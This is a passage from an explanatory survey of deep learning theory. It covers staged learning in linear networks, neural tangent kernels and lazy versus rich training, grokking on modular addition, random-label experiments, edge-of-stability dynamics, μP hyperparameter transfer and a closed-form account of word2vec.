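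During the hidden stage, a classifier can become accurate before the loss has moved, because it picks the label with the largest output, however small the outputs are. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) shows that a two-layer linear network can therefore lose accuracy during training. Early on, it tends to make the same choices as the fully trained classifier. Then the strongest mode outgrows the others, and if that mode alone gives worse answers, accuracy falls until the weaker modes catch up, even though the loss keeps decreasing throughout. A one-layer network has no such stage.

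Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions one or two at a time. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss when inputs are correlated. The formulas predicted simulated training well but remain a conjecture. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) replaces gradient flow with the noisy gradients of small batches. The modes still appear from strongest to weakest, but take longer.

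Changing the learning rule can reverse the order in which a network learns patterns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyzes spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of Muon that gives every mode in a table of weights an equally large update. In the example above, b and c then grow at the same constant speed for both modes, so a grows as the square of time. The mode with s = 4 takes twice as long to finish as the mode with s = 1, so the network finishes learning the weaker pattern first. Learning stronger patterns first therefore results from gradient descent from small weights and is not a general law of layered networks.

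### Networks that are linear in their weights

The opposite simplification keeps the nonlinear functions of x but makes the output linear in the weights. It uses the Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point by its tangent:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the list of starting parameters, and ∇f contains the slope of the output (not the loss) with respect to each parameter. The approximation fixes these slopes at their starting values. Training then amounts to linear regression, with one fixed feature of x for each parameter.

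When the network takes a small training step on an example x′, its output for another input x changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this quantity its name. A kernel measures similarity between inputs, and this one measures how much training on x′ changes the network's output for x. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, with the usual scaling of the weights, the kernel stops depending on the random draw of the starting weights and depends only on their variance, the depth and the nonlinear function. It also stays constant throughout training, which makes the tangent approximation exact.

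With a fixed kernel and squared error, theorists can solve the training equation for any training set. They split the error into patterns, the eigenvectors of the kernel on the training examples. Each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue, so patterns with large eigenvalues shrink fastest. The order in which the network learns the patterns depends on the inputs and the architecture but not on the correct outputs, whereas in the linear network trained from small weights it depended on how strongly the inputs predicted the outputs.

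At the end of training, the network makes the same prediction as kernel regression, which is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. If there is one training example x₁ with the answer y₁, and the network's output starts at zero, the final prediction for a new input x is y₁·K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), where K measures the similarity between two inputs. If x is half as similar to x₁ as x₁ is to itself, the prediction is y₁/2.

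### Calculating test error from a kernel

Once training reduces to kernel regression, theorists can also calculate the average error on new examples. Simon and colleagues credit several groups with formulas for this. One version, which Simon published with another team in 2023, needs the kernel's eigenvalues λᵢ on the data distribution, and the size vᵢ of each corresponding pattern in the function to be learned. For n noise-free training examples, the calculation starts by finding the number κ that satisfies

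Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n

Each term Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is the fraction of pattern i that the network learns on average. These fractions add up to n, so the patterns in effect compete for a fixed amount of learning. The expected squared error is

n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²

Suppose a kernel has 10 patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 20 training examples. Then κ is about 0.091, and the network learns 92% of each strong pattern but only 1% of each weak one. The test error is about 1.2% of the target's average square if the target consists only of strong patterns, and about 170% if it consists only of weak ones, which is worse than predicting zero for every input. The same network with the same amount of data can therefore succeed or fail depending on the target, and the formula gives both errors without any training.

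The eigenvalues do depend on the unknown data distribution, so anyone who applies the formula to natural images has to estimate them from samples.

### Why a fixed kernel rules out feature learning

A linear network with one input, one output and m hidden units shows what goes wrong in the infinitely wide limit. Its output is (1/√m)·Σcᵢbᵢx, where the weights bᵢ and cᵢ start with a typical size of 1. Its kernel is xx′ times the average of bᵢ² + cᵢ², which is about 2xx′ at the start of training.

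Suppose the slope of the output starts near 0 and training raises it to 4. With 100 hidden units, each weight typically moves by about 0.2, and the kernel grows by about 8%. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.02, and the kernel grows by less than 0.1%. Each weight hardly has to change because so many contribute to the output. The hidden activations hardly change either, and any definition of feature learning requires them to change.

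The kernel's factor b² + c² also appeared in the fifth step of the linear derivation, where its growth from 0.002 to 8 as the stronger mode developed caused the sudden drop in the loss. In a very wide linear network with the usual scaling, the factor stays at about 2. With white inputs, the modes with s = 4 and s = 1 then both reach half strength at 0.35τ, and the plateaus disappear. Two networks with the same formula for f can therefore have very different training curves because of the scale of their weights.

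Theorists call training with a nearly fixed kernel "lazy". Simon and colleagues note that lazy networks often need more data than real ones, because their features can't adapt to the task. They also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which starts from already good weights, is close to lazy, so the theory may apply to that stage.

An infinitely wide network can still learn features if its output is divided by m instead of √m and its learning rate is raised to match. With this scaling, the kernel in the example grows about fourfold at any width. The resulting limit is called "rich". Researchers can move a network between the two regimes by changing its output scale, so they can test feature learning by experiment. But the rich limit has no single formula like kernel regression, so theorists have mostly solved it for particular tasks.

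### Networks that are nonlinear in both

Practical networks are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights. Simon and colleagues list a growing number of solved models of this kind, but say that no general framework connects them.

In multi-index models, the target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* conjectures how long a network takes to learn such a target from a number called the leap, which is roughly how many new inputs the network has to discover at once. With 100 inputs that are each +1 or −1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new input to those before it. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. The conjectured training times are roughly proportional to 100² and 100³, so the product alone should take about 100 times as long to learn. The paper proves a version of the conjecture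 for two-layer networks and normally distributed inputs, under extra conditions on the training method.

Modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, has become another standard test case. With modulus p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers who examined networks trained on this task found weights shaped like waves. Kunin and colleagues derived where the waves come from and the order in which they appear.

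The network has one hidden layer, whose units square the sums they receive. Each number is represented by a fixed list of p values, the template, rotated by that many places. Fourier analysis writes the template as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Waves suit the task because squaring cos A + cos B produces the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The cos(A + B) term depends only on the sum and wraps around automatically because cosine is periodic. Hidden units with differently shifted waves can cancel the unwanted terms.

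At the start, all the weights are tiny and the network's output is almost zero, so the hidden units don't affect one another. Each unit changes in the direction that makes its output correlate best with the remaining error. While a unit is small, the proportions among its weights change much faster than their size, so it settles into its best direction before it noticeably affects the network's output. Kunin and colleagues proved that this direction is a pure wave at the template's strongest frequency, and that there is no other local maximum where a unit could get stuck.

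The best achievable correlation depends on the cube of the frequency's amplitude, so units grow about eight times more slowly on a frequency with half the amplitude. Once some units are large enough to matter, they fit their frequency and the loss drops. The remaining error has the same form with that frequency removed, and the process repeats with the frequency that has the next largest amplitude.

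Kunin and colleagues tested this with p = 20, 18 hidden units and a template made from three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. In their theory, learning a wave lowers the loss by its squared size divided by p, so the loss should start at 6.56 and drop to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. Gradient descent learned the waves in the predicted order, and a simulation of the theory from the same starting weights closely matched the training run. The derivation by hand is less complete, because it assumes that a whole group of units starts growing together and gives only a lower bound for the time of each drop. Nobody has proved in general that the two-stage procedure matches gradient flow, although Kunin and colleagues proved it for a simpler kind of linear network.

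The test also used a convenient template, whose frequencies differ in size. Most studies of modular addition instead represent a number by a single 1 among zeros, which contains every frequency in equal amounts, so they can't be ranked by size. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, examined this case with the loss function normally used for classification. They trained a network of 512 hidden units with p = 23. Each unit ended up with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies possible for this p.

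In their equations, each unit starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which grow separately while the weights are small. Let α and β be the sizes of one frequency in the unit's input and output weights, and let D measure how far the two waves are out of alignment. Then

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

and D itself moves towards zero. Frequencies that start larger or better aligned grow faster, and growth speeds up further growth. In the simplest solution, with perfect alignment, a frequency that starts twice as large as another is 11 times as large by the time it has grown tenfold. If all the frequencies start at the same size, the best-aligned one wins. This is more detailed than the average-case predictions that Simon and colleagues hope for, because it uses a unit's starting weights to predict which frequency that unit will learn.

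These equations assume that the units square their inputs, whereas the trained network used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. He and colleagues justified the substitution by replacing ReLU with other functions after training. With squares, fourth powers or absolute values, the network still got every answer right. With cubes, or with no nonlinear function, it got about 4% right, no better than guessing among 23 answers. So the trained network relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which squaring also has. This supports the simplification for the finished network, but not necessarily for every stage of training.

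Both derivations assume the network trains on all p² pairs of numbers, so they don't explain how it answers pairs it has never seen. He and colleagues studied this experimentally by holding back a quarter of the pairs. The network first fitted the training pairs and did well on the held-back pairs only much later, a delay called grokking. During the delay, weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, removed the leftover frequencies from each unit.

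*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theory assumes waves are relevant to modular addition. It instead starts from statistics of the training data and investigates why gradient descent should select waves. The objection has some force because researchers had found the waves in trained networks before theorists set out to derive them. It is weaker against Kunin and colleagues, who use waves only as coordinates that can describe any weights, and then prove that a single wave is best.

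The same method has since led to results that nobody had first observed in a trained network. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extended it from adding two numbers to combining a sequence of k moves from any finite group, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube. No linear network can do this task. They proved that a two-layer network learns it one component at a time, in an order that depends on how the moves are encoded, and that the number of hidden units it needs grows roughly as 2ᵏ, reaching about 65,000 for 16 moves. They also constructed deeper networks that combine neighbouring moves in pairs and need only about four layers for 16 moves, though this doesn't guarantee that training will find such networks.

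### Carrying a mechanism over to larger networks

An exact solution explains why something happens in one model, but theorists have only partly answered whether the same cause is at work in larger networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) derive learning in stages for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. Each stage brings more hidden units, image filters or attention heads into use.

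*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result about the first stage of training. Along the fastest route away from near-zero weights, one mode dominates each of the deeper layers, and in the 16th layer it is at least twice as strong as any other. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the rest of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

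A researcher can't tell from a large model's loss curve alone whether the model learns in steps or trains lazily. Large models usually improve smoothly, and both mechanisms can produce a smooth curve. Lazy training does, and when Martin and colleagues let the number of modes go to infinity, the steps merged into a smooth curve too. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to measure which patterns the model learns first, or how much its hidden activations change.

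Experiments of this kind can't refute the derivation for linear networks, which is mathematics, but they can show that it doesn't describe some other network. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compared how quickly networks learned simple and complicated mappings. Networks usually learned the simple ones faster, as the linear theory would suggest. A ResNet trained on images did so with plain stochastic gradient descent, but with Adam it learned the complicated ones faster. Most of the derivations above assume gradient descent, while engineers generally train language models with Adam or, more recently, Muon.

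## Controlled experiments that change one ingredient

To see what the learning rate does in microgpt, a programmer can change it from 0.01 to 0.02 and run the file again. The seed stays the same, so any difference in the loss comes from that one edit. In larger networks, rounding also makes runs differ, so the effect of an edit has to be larger than the differences caused by rounding. Researchers have found such effects by changing the labels, the scale of the output, the learning rate and the width.

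### Replacing the labels with random ones

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) changed only the data, keeping the architecture, learning rule and hyperparameters the same. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, each with one of ten labels, such as "frog" or "truck". The researchers replaced every label with one drawn at random, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck", and the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures.

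| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks fitted the true labels perfectly and the random ones almost as well. On new pictures, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, at 10% accuracy. Fitting the random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The result was similar on ImageNet, where a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels on 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. When the team replaced the pictures with noise, the small Inception network started to fit them sooner than it had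 fitted real pictures with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ from one another more than pictures of the same kind of object do.

Training on random labels ruled out a family of explanations for why networks do well on new examples. Theorists had tried to prove bounds on the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy, and many of these bounds depended only on the architecture, the learning rule and the number of examples. Such a bound has the same value whether the labels are true or random. The small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points with random labels, so any correct bound of this kind must be at least 90 points for that network. With true labels the gap was about 14 points, and the bound is too loose to explain why it was that small.

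Theorists used a measure called Rademacher complexity in such bounds. It measures how well the best network of a given architecture can match random labels of +1 and −1, which is nearly what the experiment tested. Its highest value is 1, and Zhang and colleagues infer that it is close to 1 for the networks they tested, which makes the bound too loose to be informative. Uniform stability measures how much replacing a single training example could change the trained network. It also ignores the labels, so it can't distinguish real labels from random ones.

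The usual training procedure reached networks that had memorized 50,000 meaningless labels. This counts against a possible defense of the older theory, that training reaches only the simple functions among the many an architecture may be able to represent. The usual precautions against memorizing don't explain the difference either. On ImageNet with true labels, switching off random cropping, dropout (which ignores randomly chosen units during training) and weight decay lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With dropout and weight decay on, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

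The older theorems remain true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that these theorems guarantee good results for every possible data distribution, and that a network can do well on the distributions that suit it without such a guarantee. The result is also compatible with explanations that take the labels into account, such as the kernel formula for test error, which depends on the target.

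Many researchers now suggest that training picks the simplest network that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this idea is appealing because of the older theory but lacks that theory's proofs. The older theorems concerned the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single trained network to good predictions. How simple one function is also depends on the language used to describe it.

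Zhang and colleagues had already found this problem in models that are linear in their weights. When such a model can fit its data in many ways, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. On handwritten digits, that solution had a size of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a standard filter raised the size to 390 but lowered the error to 0.6%. Smaller weights therefore did not indicate better predictions when the images were represented differently.

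*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) gives evidence that networks trained on random labels do more than memorize. It trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then continued training it on different pictures. Under some conditions the earlier training helped, even when the new labels were real. The random labels contained no information about the pictures, so the benefit must have come from the pictures themselves, which means the data distribution affected what the network learned. Under other conditions the earlier training did harm, because the later layers had become too specialized.

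### Multiplying the output

Very wide networks can train lazily, meaning their weights hardly move and their features stay fixed. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model, wide or not, trains lazily when its output is multiplied by a large number α, provided the output starts near zero.

A network with two weights shows why. Let f(x) = α(bc − 1)x, with b = c = 1 at the start, so the output is initially zero. Suppose training raises the slope of f to 2. The two weights stay equal, so they grow until α(b² − 1) = 2. Each weight reaches about 4.6 if α is 0.1, but only about 1.03 if α is 30. The derivative of the output with respect to b is αcx, so it becomes 4.6 times as large in the small-α network but changes by only 3% in the large-α network. The tangent approximation therefore remains accurate throughout training in the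 large-α network.

Changing α alone also changes the speed of training. A multiplier of 30 makes every slope of the output 30 times as large, so a step with the same learning rate changes the output 900 times as much. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) therefore divides the learning rate by α² to keep the early speed the same. Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by α², which has the same effect.

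Simon and colleagues reproduced a version of the experiment in which a "student" network with 200 hidden units learned to copy a "teacher", a fixed network with three hidden units. Each input was two numbers. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the weights stayed almost where they had started, even though the loss fell. In the original figure, Chizat and colleagues changed the size of the starting weights instead. For a two-layer network of this kind, doubling them is equivalent to multiplying α by four.

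Both kinds of training can fit the examples, but their performance on new ones differs. In a harder version with 100 input numbers, 50 hidden units and 1,000 examples, the test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the value for the linearized model.

Chizat and colleagues then tried VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with values of α from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped sharply as α grew and then reached a plateau. To check that the network had become lazy, they counted how many of its hidden units responded to the same pictures after training as before. They also compared wider versions of two networks:

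| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Another method, which uses random features and never adapts them, had reached 84.2%. The accuracy of ordinary image classifiers collapses when they are made lazy, which is strong evidence that they aren't normally lazy. But the collapse probably overstates the value of feature learning, because the lazy networks failed to fit even their training images. The linearized problem was badly conditioned, so some patterns of error shrank far too slowly. Other researchers designed a linearized network that avoids this problem, and it scored 77.4%.

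Researchers have since used the same multiplier, α, to study grokking, the delay that appeared in modular addition. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* attributes the delay to networks that begin lazily and only later learn features. Researchers can test this explanation directly by varying α, instead of waiting for a network that happens to show the delay.

### Changing the learning rate

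Theorists can calculate the largest stable learning rate exactly when the loss is a simple bowl, L(x) = ½λx². Here x is the distance from the bottom and λ (lambda) is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a step of gradient descent changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ is below 2/η. With η = 0.05, the limit is 40. A curvature of 30 gives a factor of −0.5, so an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and soon approaches zero. A curvature of 50 gives a factor of −1.5, so the same error becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and reaches about 58 after ten steps.

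In a bowl with many dimensions, the loss along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate bowl with its own λ. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the first to cross the limit of 2/η. Near any point, a bowl approximates a network's loss, so theorists tended to assume that successful training keeps the sharpness below that limit.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using all the pictures at every step. With a learning rate so small that the limit was 600, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run but never reached the limit. They call this rise progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200, and the weights began swinging back and forth along the sharpest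 direction, further each time. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped.

If the loss were exactly a quadratic bowl, training would then have failed. Instead, the sharpness stayed at about 200 or slightly above, and the loss kept falling over the long run, although it often rose from one step to the next. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

They also changed the learning rate in the middle of a run. They trained with a limit of 200 until the sharpness settled there, then cut the learning rate at step 6,000, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit. The checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B couldn't provide this comparison, but in the small network, cutting the learning rate clearly caused the rise.

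Another test changed the learning rule by adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and changes the stability limit on a bowl-shaped loss. If β is the fraction carried over, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η for standard momentum. For Nesterov momentum, a variant that calculates the slope slightly further ahead, it is (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)). With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these limits are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with both versions at several values of β, and each time the sharpness rose to the calculated limit and levelled off. The match with 2/η under plain gradient descent is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

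The pattern held for eleven architectures trained on the 5,000 pictures with each of two loss functions, and for three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. It also held for a Transformer (the kind of network used in language models) trained on Wikipedia text, a deep linear network and a small network trained on an artificial task. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the sharpness typically fell again near the end of training.

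Taking smaller steps to avoid the edge of stability is impractical. For one of the standard classifiers, the sharpness would have risen from about 6 to 2,228 under gradient flow, so training with a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps. Training took 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5.

The exact rule holds only when each training step uses every example. With the small batches that engineers normally use, the sharpness doesn't always settle, and nobody can calculate its level from the hyperparameters alone. Larger learning rates and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness.

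### Why the sharpness stops rising

In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues explained what keeps the sharpness near the limit, an effect they call self-stabilization. A quadratic approximation of the loss misses this effect because its curvature is the same everywhere. The next term in the Taylor expansion, the cubic term, describes how the curvature changes from place to place.

Consider the loss L(x, y) = ½yx² − 2y, which is about the simplest one with such a term. At x = 0 the sharpness is y. The −2y makes the loss fall as y grows, so it plays the part of progressive sharpening. Gradient descent updates the two numbers as follows:

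x → (1 − ηy)x and y → y + η(2 − ½x²)

1. With η = 0.05 and x near zero, y rises by 0.1 at each step.
2. Once y passes 40, the factor 1 − ηy is below −1, so x swings from side to side and grows.
3. When x² exceeds 4, the term −½x² outweighs the 2, and y starts to fall. It makes no difference whether x is positive or negative, because the term contains its square.
4. Once y drops below 40, x shrinks and the cycle starts again.

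In a network, swings along the sharpest direction likewise push the weights towards places with lower sharpness. This feedback keeps training stable even if the loss wasn't flat enough to begin with.

Following every swing is hard, especially when several directions reach the limit at once, because their swings affect each other and can become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, calculate the average path instead. Let w be the averaged weights, S(w) the sharpness and σ² the average squared size of the swings. The swings to either side cancel, but their squares don't, which leaves

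dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The authors call this equation a central flow. To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η once it gets there. Only one value holds it still:

σ² = 2∇S·(−∇L)/‖∇S‖²

In the example with x and y, this gives σ² = 4, which is the value of x² at which the two forces on y balance. The general version handles any number of directions at the limit and becomes ordinary gradient flow when there are none.

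Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six architectures. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer to classify images from part of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a Transformer and Mamba to sort short sequences. They started the real training run and the central flow from the same weights and measured the distance between them as training went on.

In the Vision Transformer run, with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue did so around step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from gradient flow. The equation also gave the size of the swings in each direction and the average training loss, which is higher than the loss along the central flow by σ²/η when the weights swing along one direction. Across the six architectures, the real weights generally stayed much closer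 to the central flow than to gradient flow.

The match was worse at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks whose activation functions have corners, such as ReLU. It was also generally worse with cross-entropy than with squared error. The method covers gradient descent and two versions of RMSProp (Adam without the running average of gradients), but only when every step uses all the training examples.

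Using the equation, the team could also remove the swings' effect on curvature, which is impossible in the real algorithm. Without this effect, the flow for RMSProp moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and lowered the loss more slowly, so the swings help RMSProp train faster. In plain gradient descent, the swings slow training because they prevent some of the movement that would lower the loss.

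This is one of the best quantitative results in the field, since it follows the weights themselves and not only an average such as the loss. But calculating the central flow takes much more computation than training the network, because it requires repeatedly finding the sharpest directions and third derivatives of the loss. The derivation also isn't rigorous. It relies on experiments for the plateau at 2/η and doesn't explain why the sharpness rises in the first place.

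Theorists have proved more about simpler cases. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and proves why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) continues this work, using the mathematics of systems whose long-term behaviour changes suddenly when a setting is adjusted.

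### Widening the network

Width is harder to change on its own, because a step with the same learning rate has a larger effect in a wider network. For example, a hidden unit might multiply n inputs, each about 1 in size, by weights and add up the products. The starting weights are random and about 1/√n in size, so the products mostly cancel and the sum is about 1 at any width.

The changes from a training step don't cancel in this way, because every weight moves in the direction that pushes the sum towards a lower loss. With Adam, each weight moves by roughly η however small its slope is, so the sum can change by about nη. For η = 0.001, that is about 0.26 at a width of 256 and about 4.1 at a width of 4,096, which would be much larger than the original sum. Dividing the learning rate by 16 in the wider network brings the change back to about 0.26. The learning rate for hidden layers should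 therefore be proportional to 1/n.

The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules like this for every kind of layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it in 2021. They wrote each hyperparameter as a constant times a power of the width n, such as η = η₀nᶜ, and worked out which exponents give sensible training as n goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues explain that every choice that lets the network train without blowing up leads to either the lazy limit, where the features stay frozen, or the rich limit, where they change. μP is the choice that gives the rich limit.

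In 2022 Yang and colleagues trained Transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text, trying a range of learning rates for each. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the standard rules, but stayed nearly constant under μP. An engineer can therefore find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate on a model with 40 million parameters and used it to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the original.

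The derivation applies to infinite width and doesn't show how quickly the best learning rate converges as width increases. This matters because a real model's width is much smaller than the size of its dataset. According to Simon and colleagues, work by Ghosh and colleagues and by Hayou in 2025, following earlier work by Noci and colleagues, partly answers this question. Under μP, a few statistics based on eigenvalues converge quickly as width increases, and they roughly determine the best hyperparameters.

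Researchers have also extended the approach to depth. In a residual network, each layer adds a contribution to a running total, so a deeper network needs smaller contributions. Theorists can multiply each contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, which for 100 layers means 0.01 or 0.1. With 1/depth the total changes smoothly from layer to layer, while with 1/√depth it changes like a random walk. In 2025 Dey and colleagues found that Transformers reach different kinds of solution under the two rules. Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which large-depth limit is more important. Others are working out similar rules for networks that send each input to a few of many "expert" subnetworks, which can grow in both number and size.

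### Whether μP needed a theory

μP is the most useful product of this kind of theory so far, so sceptics have asked whether the theory was necessary. The argument from a single hidden unit takes only a few lines and already gives the 1/n rule, and a simple linear network with several layers gives much of the rest. An engineer could also skip the mathematics, find the best learning rate at four or five widths and fit a curve.

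The few-line argument is still a first-principles theory, because it predicts an exponent from the architecture and the learning rule before anyone trains a network. If it is enough, Yang and Hu's more elaborate mathematics was less necessary than it looked, but the case for deriving rules from the ingredients gets stronger.

Trial and error is a more serious alternative, because it would probably have found the rule for the learning rate. But it takes many more training runs when several settings have to change together. The input, hidden and output layers each have their own starting scale and learning rate, which makes six exponents. Trying three values of each would take 729 combinations, each trained at several widths. Yang and Hu's analysis identifies the right combination and explains what goes wrong with the others. However, engineers trust μP because experiments showed that it works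 at ordinary widths, which the theory alone didn't establish.

Engineers had a rule of thumb that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, while halving the number of steps, leaves training almost unchanged. Theorists later explained it by treating the noise from small batches as a random force on the weights. In 2022 Malladi and colleagues extended the analysis to Adam and similar optimizers, for which the old rule is wrong. They found that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs a learning rate only twice as large.

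### Running such experiments on large models

The edge-of-stability experiments would be very hard to repeat on a large language model. For OLMo-2 7B, one step of gradient descent on all the pretraining text would take about as much computation as its entire pretraining run, and the experiments on small networks needed hundreds or thousands of steps. Cohen and colleagues argue that size itself probably doesn't matter, since researchers have seen similar behaviour on ImageNet and in machine translation. Small batches do affect the results, though, and large models always train with batches that are small compared with their datasets.

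The random-label result also applies only partly to language models. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on the same pictures many times, and the networks began to fit the random labels only after several passes. Language models usually see most of their text once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize all of it. The argument about bounds that ignore the labels still applies to them, but there is less need to explain how a model can fit its training data perfectly without doing worse on new data.

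μP is easier to test at scale because it predicts what should stay the same as a network grows. Researchers can do most of the work on small models, where a hundred runs are affordable, and then check the prediction with a few runs of a large one. Those few runs can show that the transferred learning rate works well, but showing that it is the best one would require training the large model at other learning rates too.

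## Predicting results on natural data from measured statistics

The derivations so far mostly used convenient data, such as uncorrelated inputs or the numbers on a clock face. Nobody has a formula for natural data such as Wikipedia articles or photographs, but theorists can measure some statistics of the training data and use them to derive what a network will learn. Engineers similarly use the measured viscosity of water to derive its flow through a pipe. This doesn't weaken their derivation, because they don't get the viscosity from the pipe whose flow they want to predict. Theorists of deep learning have tried this approach, with varying success, for word vectors, generated pictures and the loss curves of language models.

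### Word vectors from word counts

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives every word in a vocabulary a list of numbers called a vector. Training raises the product of two words' vectors (multiply matching entries, then add) if the words appeared near each other in the text, and lowers it if the program paired them at random. The finished vectors can be used to complete analogies, although word2vec isn't trained to do this. For example, the vector for "paris" minus the vector for "france" plus the vector for "japan" is close to the vector for "tokyo".

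*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses counts of words to derive the vectors that a slightly simplified version of word2vec learns.

1. Count the words. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j appear near each other. If the two words have nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ.
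2. Simplify the loss. Word2vec's loss contains logarithms and exponentials of the vector products. A Taylor expansion around zero replaces them with the product and its square.
3. Reweight the pairs so that very common words such as "the" don't dominate. Word2vec does something similar by skipping many occurrences of common words.
4. Complete the square. If W is the table of vectors, with one row per word, the loss becomes the squared difference between WWᵀ and a fixed table M, apart from constants. The entries of M are

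Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)
5. M splits into modes. With d numbers per word, the best possible W contains the d strongest. When training starts from tiny random weights, the modes appear one at a time, strongest first, as in Saxe's linear networks. A mode with eigenvalue λ and starting size s₀ appears after a time of about (1/λ)·ln(λ/s₀²).

Each entry in the table M measures how much more or less often two words appear together than they would by chance. The entry is 1 if they appear together three times as often as chance would produce, 0 if they appear together exactly as often as chance, and −2 if they never appear together.

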